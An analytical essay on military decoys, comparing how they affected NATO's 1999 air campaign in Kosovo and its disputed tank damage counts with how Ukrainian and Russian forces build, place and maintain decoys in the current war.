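Pilots had to see mobile targets to bomb them, so cloud kept many aircraft from attacking anything. According to Nardulli and colleagues, clouds covered 50–100% of the sky 72% of the time, and the weather was good overall on only 21 of the 78 days. Lambeth puts cloud cover above 50% for more than 78% of the war and counts 24 days on which strikes could go ahead unimpeded. Both report that weather stopped 3,766 planned flights, including 1,029 meant for "close air support", which was what the Air Force usually called attacks on fielded forces in Kosovo, even though NATO had no troops there to support.

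On clear days, pilots had to search from high altitude. General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, initially kept aircraft at 15,000 feet (about 4,600 meters) or higher, out of reach of most guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Haun reports a floor of 10,000 feet above the ground for his own missions. At 4,600 meters, a sharp naked eye can separate details about 1.3 meters apart, so a tank is little more than a speck. A-10 pilots had no targeting cameras and used commercially available 20-power binoculars, which showed far more detail but only over a small area.

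Yugoslav air defenders helped protect the hidden vehicles just by keeping enough missiles and guns working to hold NATO aircraft at high altitude. They shot down only two aircraft, but flying lower might not have helped NATO find more vehicles. When Haun flew lower, he had to keep maneuvering to avoid fire and had no time to search. Nardulli and colleagues doubt that pilots could have tracked vehicles in such rough country even from a much lower altitude.

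The rules of engagement required pilots to positively identify targets and forbade attacks on military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. NATO tightened the rules after American F-16s attacked a convoy near Djakovica in April, mistaking it for a military column, and killed more than 60 refugees. Pilots then needed clearance from the operations center in Vicenza, Italy, unless a target was plainly military, such as a tank in the open. Short often made the decision himself, after checking a second source such as live drone video. Meanwhile the aircraft circled, and some ran low on fuel and had to leave.

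Lambeth thinks the rules hampered the hunt for mobile targets far more than the altitude limit did, but Haun says the threat from air defenses, not the rules, limited what pilots could achieve. The effects of the rules and the altitude limit are hard to separate, because the rules required pilots to identify targets, which was difficult from that height. Pilots could have bombed anything suspicious from 15,000 feet if the rules had allowed it, and they would have met the strict rules more often if they could have flown low safely.

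Sightings also reached pilots slowly. A report typically went from a sensor to an airborne control center, then to a forward air controller (a pilot who finds targets and directs other aircraft onto them), and finally to the aircraft with the bombs. *A-10 FACs over Kosovo* (Haun, 2003) reports that about 30 qualified pilots flew most of the A-10 controller missions. The American E-8 Joint STARS radar aircraft could detect moving vehicles but couldn't see behind ridges or tell a military convoy from a column of refugees. Operators could identify vehicles on the Predator drone's live video, but commanders often sent the drone to monitor refugees instead.

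Haun found that reports more than six hours old rarely led to a successful strike. This roughly fits the Belgrade official's claim that batteries moved every 12 hours. If NATO spotted a battery at a random point in that cycle, there would be a one in two chance that it was still there six hours later. The match may be a coincidence, since the official was talking about missile batteries and Haun about targets in general.

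The lack of a ground threat also made it easier to hide tanks. On the day the bombing began, President Clinton said publicly that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight. An army that expects an invasion has to put tanks on the roads it means to block, where aircraft can find them. The Yugoslav army could keep its tanks hidden because it did not need them to fight the KLA, its only opponent on the ground, or to expel civilians, which it did with rifles and cars.

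The argument that a ground threat exposes armor is strong, but the fighting at Mount Pastrik, on the Albanian border, is weak evidence for it. The KLA attacked there at the end of May, late in the war, and Yugoslav troops had to come out of hiding to meet the offensive. Admiral James Ellis, the NATO operational commander, concluded that air strikes had worked against armor only after this attack began. Yet a later search of the area found no destroyed equipment. The weather also became consistently good only in late May, so clearer skies could explain part of any improvement in the strikes.

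### Two strikes checked on the ground

Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo as a forward air controller and carried out 73 strikes. In May 2010 he visited six of the sites with a local driver who translated for him. He describes two of the strikes in detail, one successful and one not.

On 8 April 1999 the sky finally cleared enough for Haun to attack. The crew of a Joint STARS aircraft reported a 50-vehicle convoy west of Pristina, the provincial capital, but when Haun flew over it he saw refugees. The crew then relayed a Predator's sighting of a tank and two armored personnel carriers moving east near his position. He saw one large and two small armored vehicles approaching a junction in a village. On his cockpit video the large one looked like a self-propelled howitzer, so the report of a tank was apparently wrong. He fired a heat-guided missile at it. The vehicle burst into flames, and black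 smoke and sparks suggested that something inside had also exploded.

Eleven years later two brothers, both former KLA fighters, showed Haun the yard where Serbian soldiers had kept a tracked artillery piece and two personnel carriers beneath a raised building. One brother said he had watched from three kilometers away as the missile hit the artillery piece, which was pulling out to follow the carriers. Shrapnel had marked the nearby houses. Haun doubts the brothers' casualty figures, but their description of the target matched his.

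The howitzer was hidden from pilots inside the building until it drove out on a clear day in view of a drone. Haun never attacked another moving vehicle during the war, and never again received a live description and coordinates from a Predator.

The second strike followed an apparent success elsewhere. On 11 May a Predator spotted 20 military vehicles moving into a large L-shaped building. Two A-10s from Haun's squadron fired on it, and the pilots reported secondary explosions and an odd, pale yellowish-green smoke. Haun decided to look for similar buildings in villages where intelligence officers had recently reported tanks.

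The next day, near Viti in southeastern Kosovo, he found a metal barn about 60 meters long. Muddy tracks from heavy vehicles led to it from a group of empty, freshly dug earth banks like those the Serbs used to shelter tanks along the border. He radioed a description and, while refueling, received permission to attack. He then called in two Turkish F-16s. He dropped two 500-pound bombs to mark the barn, and one hit it. The F-16s then bombed it too. The barn burned with the same yellowish-green smoke. For more than a decade he counted the strike as a success.

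In 2010 the family who owned the farm told him that Serbian tanks had used the barn and made the tracks, but that the troops had left the day before the attack. The family had then moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep, and the bombs destroyed all of it. The farmer and his wife were in the attached house when the first bomb hit, and escaped into the woods.

The tracks, the earth banks and the reports of armor in the village that Haun relied on all came from real tanks. The strike failed because the evidence was about a day old. The smoke rose from a barn with no armor in it, so the same kind of smoke the day before was poor evidence that the L-shaped building had held any.

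Haun calls his evidence anecdotal and biased. He relied on witnesses' memories of events 11 years earlier. Unexploded bombs kept him near the major roads, away from where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys, so he could learn almost nothing from his visits about how often he had bombed a fake. The visits do support his advice about identification, because witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target himself and contradicted his report of the one strike in which he had inferred what was inside.

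### How much the decoys added

The barn shows that hiding and moving equipment could make NATO waste bombs even without decoys. Haun saw more decoys as the war went on, but Lambeth reports that by the end of the third week NATO analysts had not been able to confirm the destruction of a single Yugoslav military vehicle. If Haun's impression is right, decoys can't be the main reason for this poor start, when cloud and dispersal were already hindering the strikes.

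Pilots had to see their targets, so decoys could draw fire only on the minority of days when the sky was clear enough for aircraft to attack. On those days, other conditions may have favored the decoys. A report of a parked tank was out of date within hours, while a report of a dummy stayed accurate for as long as the dummy stood there. The rules of engagement probably also made pilots more likely to hit decoys, since a dummy alone in a field was easier to attack than a real tank beside a farmhouse. Both effects are inferred from how the strikes worked, and nobody has measured either.

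By Andrew's figures, NATO destroyed two of Yugoslavia's three static SA-2 missile battalions and 70% of its static SA-3 sites, but only three of its 22 mobile SA-6 systems. Mobility seems to have made a large difference, though the comparison is rough because SA-6 crews also used their radars sparingly and the figures don't show how many decoys stood near each type.

Airmen disagree about how much trouble decoys caused. Jumper said that US forces had "plenty of bombs for decoys" and that crews immediately attacked whatever looked like a legitimate target, to avoid circling under fire. Haun describes the same practice and argues that when targets are rare and weapons plentiful, wasting some bombs is better than letting a real tank escape. He adds that an object that vanished when hit was probably a decoy. But a NATO squadron commander who reviewed an early version of Andrew's paper called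 decoys a huge problem and wanted more about them in it.

Both views can be right if the decoys wasted more of NATO's time than its bombs. Clear days were scarce, and so were pilots trained to find targets. But it isn't clear that pilots would have found real tanks in the time they spent on decoys. The Harrier pilots who saw nothing moving lacked targets of any kind, so being better at telling decoys from real equipment would not have helped them.

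Separating these causes would take Yugoslav records of where the decoys and the real vehicles stood each day, and NATO's records of what its pilots attacked. Without them, the most defensible reading is that dispersal and concealment, helped by the weather and the absence of an invading army, could have caused most of NATO's difficulty even if there had been no decoys. Decoys alone could not have caused as much difficulty if the tanks had been parked in the open, because pilots were bombing nearly everything they could see.

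## Checking whether the decoys worked: the Kosovo damage count

Most of the evidence on how well Serbian decoys performed comes from the dispute over how many tanks, armored carriers and guns NATO hit in Kosovo. NATO's analysts recorded some strikes on decoys while counting real equipment. But the rival totals for real equipment differ so widely that the decoy figures should also be treated with caution.

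### Four rival counts

| Source | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Equipment that US officials believed NATO had hit |
| Serbian commander, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Losses that he admitted |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Hits that pilots reported and at least one other source supported |
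| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks that a survey team found in July 1999 |

The Pentagon presented a chart of its figures on 10 June, just after the bombing stopped. According to Nardulli and colleagues, the chart did not specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or only attacked the items listed. Defense Secretary William Cohen nevertheless announced that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery and a third of the armored vehicles. President Clinton had made a larger claim on 23 May, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). He said that NATO had damaged or destroyed a third of the 1,100 armored vehicles in Kosovo, or about 370. The Pentagon counted only 340 tanks and carriers after two and a half more weeks of much heavier bombing.

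The Serbian figures came from General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the army in Kosovo and had good reason to understate his losses. He also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes, when NATO had lost two. Fisk reported a still lower count of Pavkovic's losses: seven tanks, three transporters and 13 anti-tank guns. But the first searches gave Pavkovic some support. By 24 June, according to The Times, NATO's troops in Kosovo had found only three crippled tanks. General Clark dismissed Pavkovic's claim as disinformation, though his own staff privately told him that it might be right.

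NATO's count of 93 tanks included self-propelled artillery (guns on armored, usually tracked vehicles that look like tanks from the air), while Newsweek's count of 14 covered only tanks. Stephen Aubin's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) reports that the survey team found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, so the figure to compare with NATO's 93 is 26.

### How the survey team and NATO counted

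Clark's survey team searched Kosovo in July 1999, at first by helicopter. When the specialists found very few tanks, Clark ordered them to drive to each site and walk the ground. They visited 429 locations and came back with 2,600 photographs.

Aubin argues that Newsweek misunderstood the team's task. The newest site was four weeks old and some were three months old, so the team could find only what the Serbs had left behind. The team's deputy leader told him that their job was "to investigate what equipment was remaining", not to count successful strikes. John Barry, who wrote the Newsweek story with Evan Thomas, disagrees in an exchange with Aubin in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He maintains that Clark sent the team precisely to check the Serbian claims. Whatever the team's purpose, a count of wrecks gives only the minimum number of vehicles hit, because it leaves out any that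 the Serbs repaired or took away.

NATO's September figures came from a larger study under the American general John Corley. About 200 people worked on it for nine weeks. They took 1,955 reports in which pilots claimed to have hit a mobile target and looked for a second source for each, such as cockpit video, satellite or drone images, a forward air controller's account, or the survey team's findings. They validated 1,102 reports, or 56%.

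Nardulli and colleagues explain that NATO called a strike "successful" if the aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target, so a validated report did not prove that a vehicle had been destroyed. A near miss that broke a tank's track could count as a success, and so could a direct hit on an unrecognized dummy.

The strength of the second source therefore matters. Both sides agree that 55% of the validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot's report. Barry adds that in just over four in ten of those cases, that source was a flash seen by an infrared satellite. If he is right, a flash was the only support for the pilot's report in about 22% of all validated strikes, or nearly 250. A flash confirms that a bomb exploded, but it looks the same whether the bomb fell on a tank, a decoy or an empty field. Aubin replies that the second source in the 55% was strong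 enough to "erase all doubt", but he doesn't explain how a flash could do that.

Corley also made the evidence sound better than it was. He told reporters that three or more sources were available more than 85% of the time. When Aubin questioned him, Corley said he had meant 85% of the 45% of strikes with stronger support, and conceded that he had been unclear.

The artillery count looks especially weak. Barry cites Air Force documents in which pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, while NATO's analysis center estimated at most 341. The survey team left these positions out because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that they had held any guns. Corley's study still arrived at 389 artillery pieces. Aubin's reply defends the study's sources in general but does not address this discrepancy.

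Newsweek also accused the Air Force of suppressing the survey team's report. Aubin describes the report as a classified working draft that several government bodies had received. The dispute matters little for the tank count, because NATO had announced the 26 wrecks in September 1999, eight months before the Newsweek story. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, reported them in The Independent on the day of NATO's announcement.

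### The 181 reported tank strikes

Castle's article also gives NATO's breakdown of the 181 strikes that pilots had reported against tanks and self-propelled guns.

| NATO's finding | Strikes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck found at the site | 26 | 14.4% |
| Hit confirmed by other sources | 67 | 37.0% |
| Duplicate report | 19 | 10.5% |
| Unconfirmed | 60 | 33.1% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5.0% |

NATO reached its total of 93 by adding the 26 wrecks to the 67 strikes with other support. Barry and Aubin disagree about where the 67 came from. According to Barry, Corley's analysts could justify counting only 77 tanks in all, and then reclassified 16 repeat hits as separate kills. Aubin says that the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that the analysts subtracted 10 they had counted twice. Both calculations give 93, so the total doesn't show which account is right. If Barry is right, up to 16 of the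 93 may be second hits on vehicles already counted.

Barry and Aubin also disagree about the role of guided weapons. Barry writes that NATO used 956 weapons against tanks, only 40 of them precision-guided. Aubin credits guided weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93. Forty weapons could hardly have destroyed 76 tanks, so either one figure is wrong or the two men are counting different things. If Barry's figure is correct, many of the unconfirmed strikes could have been unguided bombs that missed.

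### Had the Serbs removed the wrecks?

NATO had to explain why its analysts counted 93 tanks when the survey team found 26 wrecks. Corley said that armies routinely clear a battlefield to repair damaged vehicles or strip them for parts. He showed video of Serbian transporters hauling away carriers and other equipment under tarpaulins. Aircrews also reported that vehicles they had struck one day were gone the next. NATO added that the Serbs could move freely under cloud, and that pilots hesitated to attack damaged armor on its way north because they might hit civilians.

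Rebecca Grant makes the same case in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), writing that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks and had until 20 June to complete their withdrawal. Haun, the A-10 pilot who returned to Kosovo in 2010, also believes that the Serbs removed damaged vehicles. Of the equipment he attacked, they abandoned only what he hit in the war's final days. A villager told him that the Serbs had towed away some of the vehicles from his April strike and that NATO troops had taken others after the war. Haun regrets that those troops did not examine the wrecks properly as they cleared them.

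The survey team's draft contradicts NATO on whether removing equipment left marks on the ground. A 50-ton tank with a broken track gouges the ground when it is towed. Barry quotes the draft as reporting "no evidence of equipment removal", with neither tracks nor the marks of heavy transporters. Corley told reporters that the same team had found equipment towed out of bombed shelters, with scars in the earth "clearly evident in multiple examples". Nardulli and colleagues also report that the team found no drag marks. Aubin's reply mentions the video of the transporters but does not dispute the quotation from the draft. The draft is the better evidence, since the team wrote it before the public argument began.

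Barry also notes that the team found no debris in the craters. The Serbs might have hauled away a hulk, he argues, but would hardly have picked up every fragment. He adds that NATO analysts watched perhaps 90% of the Serbian withdrawal and identified only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin answers that the analysts could see only equipment still in Kosovo when the bombing stopped.

Grant's own figures weaken that answer. By 30 April NATO had validated strikes on only 11 tanks, so it must have hit the other 82 in the last 40 days of the war. The Serbs would have had to move most of the missing tanks in those weeks, when the weather was improving and more aircraft were overhead, or during the withdrawal, when NATO was watching. They could have moved some of them, but it is much harder to believe that they moved nearly all of them without leaving marks.

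Counts of departing tanks are weak evidence of how many were destroyed. Fisk reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal. Clark estimated that there had been 350 in Kosovo, and subtracting NATO's 93 leaves 257, close to the number logged. But The Times put the original number at about 300, which would leave at most 50 tanks missing. More troops left over the next three days, presumably with more tanks, which would lower the possible losses on either estimate.

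Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the Serbs removed many wrecks. The Serbs had few heavy transporters, aircraft could attack them at any time, and they had little reason to risk that for vehicles beyond repair. Nardulli and colleagues think that some bombs missed by too much to harm a tank, while others caused damage that crews could repair on the spot. They conclude that the extent of the damage remains uncertain but was probably modest, with few vehicles destroyed outright. This explanation fits the evidence better than mass removal because it doesn't require the Serbs to have hidden dozens of wrecks.

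### The arms-control declarations

Yugoslavia also had to report its heavy weapons each year under a 1996 regional arms-control agreement. Nardulli and colleagues compare its declarations for January 1999 and January 2000.

| Equipment | Before the war | After the war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 1,016 | −9 |
| Armored personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles | 787 | 767 | −20 |
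| Artillery | 1,246 | 1,210 | −36 |
| Mortars | 2,167 | 2,188 | +21 |

These totals cover the whole country. If accurate, they suggest that NATO destroyed very little. The other parties to the agreement had the right to send inspectors to check them. But Nardulli and colleagues question whether the second declaration was true, and warn that an army's holdings can change for many reasons besides combat. They accept the figures only as an indication of the overall trend.

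That caution is justified, because the declarations don't match the wrecks. Yugoslavia declared nine fewer tanks, although the survey team found 14 destroyed and Pavkovic had admitted to losing 13. It declared only one fewer self-propelled howitzer, while the team found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. The agreement may not have covered some of these types of gun, and the army may have brought replacements into service. In any case, the declarations can't establish how many tanks NATO hit to within a few dozen. They are more useful as evidence against very heavy losses, as is the British general Michael Jackson's statement that his troops had not needed to clear away hundreds of burned-out hulks.

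### Whether tanks are the right thing to count

Haun thinks the whole dispute rests on a bad measure. If air strikes frighten an army into hiding its tanks, pilots will destroy few of them, even though the strikes have kept the tanks out of the fighting. Pilots may destroy many more if the army is determined to use its tanks anyway, and still fail to stop it. The same low count could come from an effective campaign or a useless one. Haun would instead judge the strikes by whether they prevented the enemy from carrying out its plans.

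Clark made a similar argument in September 1999, when he claimed that NATO had kept the Serbian equipment "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". But the campaign failed by Haun's test, because Serbian forces went on using rifles and stolen cars to expel civilians.

Barry calls the argument that tank numbers are irrelevant "rubbish". He writes that if aircraft are poor at finding scattered vehicles in difficult country, the Air Force should either improve or stop fighting such battles. The two positions are compatible because Haun asks whether the strikes changed the course of the war, while Barry asks whether pilots could find and hit their targets. Judging the decoys requires answers to both questions. The number of decoys hit shows how often they drew fire, but not whether a real tank survived as a result.

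### How many strikes hit decoys

NATO recorded nine of the 181 reported tank strikes (5%) as hits on decoys. The largest uncertainty is the 60 strikes it could not confirm. If all 60 hit decoys, the total would rise to 69, or 38%. Aubin assumes that the 60 were probably hits on real tanks, which keeps the share at 5%.

The true number of decoys probably lies somewhere in between. An unconfirmed report could describe a decoy, a miss, a real tank that later drove off, or something else. The survey team thought it reasonable to assume that pilots had mistaken some trucks and civilian vehicles for tanks or carriers. Each such mistake among the 60 lowers the maximum possible number of decoys.

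But the share of decoys could be higher than the 38% maximum that NATO's breakdown suggests, because some of the 67 strikes that NATO did confirm may also have hit decoys. A flash detected by satellite could not have revealed a decoy, and blurred cockpit video might not have either. Only the 26 wrecks were certainly not decoys. If all 67 strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 75%, but that is very unlikely because all the supporting evidence would have to be wrong.

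The count of nine decoys may also be too low because NATO could record a decoy only if someone recognized it. Plastic and carton paper burn or blow away, and the survey team reached the sites weeks or months after the strikes, when villagers were already throwing garbage into some of the craters.

Grant reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes on all types of mobile target, or 2.3%. She had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, and her article defends NATO's count. She also misstates the share of Serbian artillery that NATO hit as 47%, when 389 of the 750 pieces that Clark estimated is 52%.

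Grant's total of 1,102 strikes is larger than the 974 items NATO claimed to have hit: 93 tanks and self-propelled guns, 153 carriers, 389 artillery pieces and mortars, and 339 other military vehicles. She doesn't itemize the remaining 128 strikes. They may consist of the 25 decoys and 103 repeat hits on equipment that NATO had already counted. The tank figures suggest this, since NATO listed duplicates and decoys separately from the 93 tanks and self-propelled guns.

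If the nine tank decoys are among Grant's 25, that leaves only 16 strikes on decoy carriers, guns and other vehicles combined. This seems low, since several accounts mention fake guns made of logs. Analysts also found it hardest to establish what had stood at a position when the target was artillery. Some of the 389 "artillery pieces" may well have been decoys made of logs on wheels, but nobody can tell how many.

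The tank figures also suggest how far decoys distorted the early damage count. Adding the duplicates and the nine decoys to NATO's 93 gives 121, almost exactly the Pentagon's June figure of 120. This could be a coincidence, but it fits CBS News' *NATO* (1999), an Associated Press report, which says NATO lowered its totals after finding repeat hits and decoys among them. If that explains the difference, decoys had inflated the June tank count by about 8%, and duplicate reports had inflated it by twice as much. The error had little military value for the Serbs because the bombing had already stopped.

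These figures can't give a false alarm rate without the number of decoys pilots examined, including those they recognized and left alone. The Times' source spoke only of a "huge number" of dummies. Nine hits on tank decoys would be an impressive result for the Serbs out of ten deployed, but a poor one out of 500.

The number of weapons NATO used on decoys is easier to estimate. By Barry's figures, pilots used about five weapons for each tank hit they claimed. At that rate, nine decoys would have drawn about 48 weapons, and 69 about 365. NATO used more than 20,000 weapons in the campaign, according to Nardulli and colleagues, so even the larger number is less than 2% of the total. These figures support Haun's argument that NATO had enough bombs to waste some on decoys, but none of the four counts measured how much flying time pilots lost to decoys on the few clear days.

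## Placing decoys and keeping them convincing: the Russia–Ukraine war

NATO pilots over Kosovo had to judge whether a suspected tank was real from several kilometers up, and could do so only in clear weather. In Ukraine, both armies keep reconnaissance drones over the front, so a drone crew that is unsure about a launcher can often keep watching it. Both sides have used decoys since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and soldiers have had to learn how to keep them convincing after setting them up. Several accounts explain how they do this, but the evidence of what the decoys have achieved is weaker, because most of it comes from people who build decoys, sell them or command the troops who use them.

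### Ukrainian decoys and their makers

The first Ukrainian decoys were improvised. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* describes a volunteer group from Zakarpattia, in far western Ukraine, that built copies of the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank missile launcher, from metal, wood and plastic drainpipe. The group dealt directly with the units that wanted decoys and sent up to 200 to the front. It also spent two months building a 14-meter copy of the D-20, a Soviet-era howitzer.

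Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining group, works on a larger scale and announced in 2023 that it had given the army more than 250 decoys. The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023) lists copies of the D-20, the American M777 howitzer, mortars and several types of radar, which workers built from whatever lay around the factory. The military often asks for a particular system, and Kyiv Post reports that it may then order dozens. The fake M777 has a barrel made of sewer pipe. Workers set off agricultural smoke bombs inside the barrel to imitate the heat of firing, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Metinvest (2023).

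Some decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, were wooden. Ukrainska Pravda's anonymous source described a far better one, which a large Ukrainian company built on a modified truck just before the real launchers arrived. It could drive, and the source said that only an expert listening to the gears could tell it from a HIMARS. A Telegraph article in the NZ Herald also mentions fake Leopard 2 tanks and Buk air defense launchers.

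Inflatech, a Czech company, sells inflatable copies of more than 30 types of equipment. It will not say whether Ukraine is a customer, but Fiorenza (2023), writing for the defense publisher Janes, learned at a trade fair that Ukraine was receiving inflatable Leopard 2A4 tanks. Each weighs 44 kilograms and, according to the company, remains stable in winds of up to 15 meters per second. Inflatech also claims that the crew of an RQ-20, a small American reconnaissance drone, would mistake the decoy for a real tank from about 1,500 meters away.

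The company gives the decoy an "optical granularity" of 0.2 meters, presumably the size of the smallest visible detail it reproduces. By the Johnson criteria, an observer needs pixels of about that size to identify a type of tank, so a closer look could expose the decoy. The company's figures for heat and "electronic" granularity are much coarser, at 0.6 and 4 meters.

Inflatech's other claims are harder to assess because the press reports describing them cite no independent tests. Briefly News' *Czech inflatable weapon decoys a hit as Ukraine war rages*, an AFP report, reports that the blower's engine also supplies the heat that infrared sensors detect. Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS inflatable decoy from Inflatech tricks Russian strike forces* describes remote-controlled tracked bases that let some models move, and a radar signature that takes 90 seconds to produce.

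Ukrainska Pravda, citing Voice of America, also reports that people who officially live in Moscow own almost half of Inflatech. It doesn't allege that anyone passed designs to the Russian army. But someone who knew exactly how a decoy looks to each sensor could tell drone crews what to check.

*The Times* (2025), Euromaidan Press' summary of that newspaper's report, says that Russian drones and satellites could by then tell traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment. So a British Ministry of Defence team of about 20 instead prints photographs of real weapons on sheets of material and ships them flat-packed to Ukraine. The decoys include copies of Challenger 2 tanks, AS-90 guns and the Raven air defense launcher, whose fake missiles contain heaters. As many as 30 decoys accompany each real vehicle.

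Colonel Olly Todd, who leads procurement for the team, believes the decoys could easily fool an observer, and according to the report they look real from as close as 25 meters. That is plausible for a single photograph, but over a day the printed highlights and shadows would stay in place while the sun moved.

### Russian decoys and the November 2026 reports

The Russian army was using inflatable decoys long before the 2022 invasion. Its main supplier was Rusbal, which also made inflatable castles for children, according to Taipei Times (2011). The Moscow Times' *Army Considers Inflatable Tanks and Planes* lists life-sized S-300 air defense missiles, tanks and fighter jets, which the company claims are extremely hard to tell from real ones by radar or satellite. Forces News reports that since 2022, Russian forces have placed inflatable jets at some northern airfields and fake T-72 tanks in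 Ukraine.

On 24 November 2026 the Telegraph published an investigation into Chinese-made replacement decoys. Its reporters found Chinese and Russian shopping sites advertising "inflatable dummy target aircraft" in Russian, and one seller boasted of hundreds of orders. HuffPost Greece's *Ρωσία* attributes some of the most elaborate advertisements to Gauss, a Chinese company with 16,000 square meters of production space. Gauss reportedly claims that its products have been combat-tested and can deceive radar. Other outlets' accounts of the investigation cite no test results to support this.

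One of the products is a fake shelter that gives off heat as if it held equipment, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"*. This could be easier to make convincing than a fake tank, since the attacker has to infer that equipment is inside. Haun made the same kind of inference about the barn near Viti, which turned out to hold sheep.

Russia imported at least $121.8 million of Chinese goods under the customs code that manufacturers of inflatable decoys use, according to OBOZ.UA's *Китай постачає Росії надувні копії танків і літаків для війни проти України*, which used data beginning in February 2022 from the trade-analysis platform Import Genius. The code also covers swimming pools, camping equipment and sports goods. At $500 each, the whole sum would have bought more than 240,000 decoys, so most of the money probably went on civilian products. In 2021,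 Russian media reported decoy purchases of only 48 million rubles, or almost $600,000.

Russia has used at least some Chinese-made decoys, according to earlier documentation cited by TechRadar. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, points out that such replicas take far fewer resources to make than real weapons. China could therefore supply many of them, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies involved seems to know how many it has supplied.

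| Decoys | Materials | Price each | Setting up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' Stugna launchers | Metal, drainpipe, wood | $78–104 at first, later about $26 | Not given | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Metinvest guns and radars | Sewer pipe, plywood, some metal | Low thousands of dollars | Soldiers assemble them in the field | Business Insider, Kyiv Post |
| Inflatech vehicles and aircraft | Synthetic silk, air blower | $10,000–100,000 | About 10 minutes, by one to four people | Briefly News, Army Recognition |
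| British flat-packs | Printed sheets | Not given | A few hours | Euromaidan Press |
| Gauss aircraft | Inflatable | Several hundred dollars for some models | Not given | TechRadar |

The prices and set-up times mostly come from the makers. Inflatech's production was small. The Los Angeles Times' *Inflatable tanks and missiles* gives a maximum of 50 decoys a month in March 2023, and AFP reported 30 to 40, across all its customers.

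### Choosing the decoys and where to put them

The most detailed account of decoy deployment is Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American air defense officers whose current posting supports military aid to Ukraine. They describe how Ukrainian crews protect the Patriot, an American air defense system with a large radar, several launchers and a generator. The officers want the US Army to adopt the practice, so their account may favor it, but their description is specific.

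A unit first decides how many decoys it needs and how good they must be. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested to Ukrainska Pravda that a delivery of Archer howitzers might come with three inflatable decoys, three plywood ones and three high-precision ones. He did not explain the mix, but the cheaper ones could stand where Russian drone operators would see them only from a distance. The American officers report that units supporting troops on the move may use fewer or cruder decoys, while a unit defending a fixed area has time to build a better site.

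Both suggestions are far below the British figure of 30 decoys per vehicle. In the US Army's Janus simulation, using more than one decoy per tank brought no further benefit. The British number may make more sense if units scatter the decoys along a long front and replace them as Russia destroys them. But a drone crew that found a dozen Ravens in one district would have good reason to suspect that most were decoys.

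Published accounts give few details about siting, presumably because the armies want to keep them secret. Ukraine's General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda that the whole subject was "not for public discussion". Some requirements follow from how drones search. A decoy should stand where a real crew would park, with a usable road and cover nearby. It should be close enough to the real unit to explain that unit's activity, but far enough away that a missile aimed at it doesn't damage the real equipment.

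Quick decisions help because decoys have to stay plausible as the real unit moves. Ukrainian brigades, and sometimes single batteries, plan their own decoys. An American Patriot battery would in practice need approval from a division or corps commander, the two officers write, and its equipment list includes nothing for building decoys.

The real equipment also has to be hard to find. Ukrainian Patriot crews strictly limit their radar and radio transmissions, which makes them harder for Russian receivers to detect and makes a silent decoy plausible. Patriot units that move less often transmit regularly, so they lack this advantage.

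### Camouflaging a decoy just enough

Ukrainska Pravda describes decoys as the only weapons that soldiers leave in plain view, but one of the requirements it takes from a French defense journal is to disguise them well enough that the enemy does not suspect a trap. Decoys need to be visible because a drone crew can't strike what it can't find, but they also need some disguise because real crews hide their launchers, and one standing uncovered in the middle of a field looks suspicious.

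The solution is to hide the decoy about as well as a tired or hurried crew would hide a real weapon. A net could cover most of a fake howitzer but leave the end of the barrel showing, or a fake launcher could stand under trees that leave it partly visible from one side. The decoy is believable because a poorly camouflaged real launcher would look much the same from above. Partial cover also hides details that the builder got wrong.

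### Making the site look used

A Patriot decoy needs the equipment that normally stands around the radar. In the American officers' opening example, which reads more like an illustration than a record of one strike, a Russian drone crew finds a launcher and a generator before the radar it is looking for. Russian bloggers later notice that the generator is the wrong type and that the interceptor missiles look like wood. Even a careful crew could miss these flaws, because jamming and air defenses have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones that send low-resolution video.

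Ukrainian teams stay near the decoy and move the fake radar, launchers and support equipment around, so a crew watching the site sees the changes it would expect from a working battery. But the French journal's requirements, as Ukrainska Pravda relays them, include using as few people as possible, because anyone near a convincing decoy is in danger. Remote-controlled bases could reduce the risk if they work as Inflatech claims. Otherwise, commanders have to weigh making the decoy more convincing against the risk to the soldiers who operate it.

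The truck-based HIMARS replica carried a crew as well, even though its purpose was to attract missiles. It also helped catch informants. Ukrainska Pravda's source said a second vehicle carried specialists with equipment, which the source did not describe, for finding people who told the Russians where HIMARS launchers were moving. Such a decoy could be useful even if no missile came, because the people reporting it would presumably have reported real launchers too.

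### After a strike

After a hit, soldiers tend the damaged decoy as if it were real equipment, so that Russian analysts will record a destroyed Patriot. In the officers' example, someone drives a tow truck up to the ruined radar. Wooden parts are cheap and easy to repair, so the team can use the decoy again, although it should probably move it first. If the radar reappeared undamaged on the same spot the next morning, the analysts could tell it was a decoy and would have reason to doubt the kill they recorded the day before.

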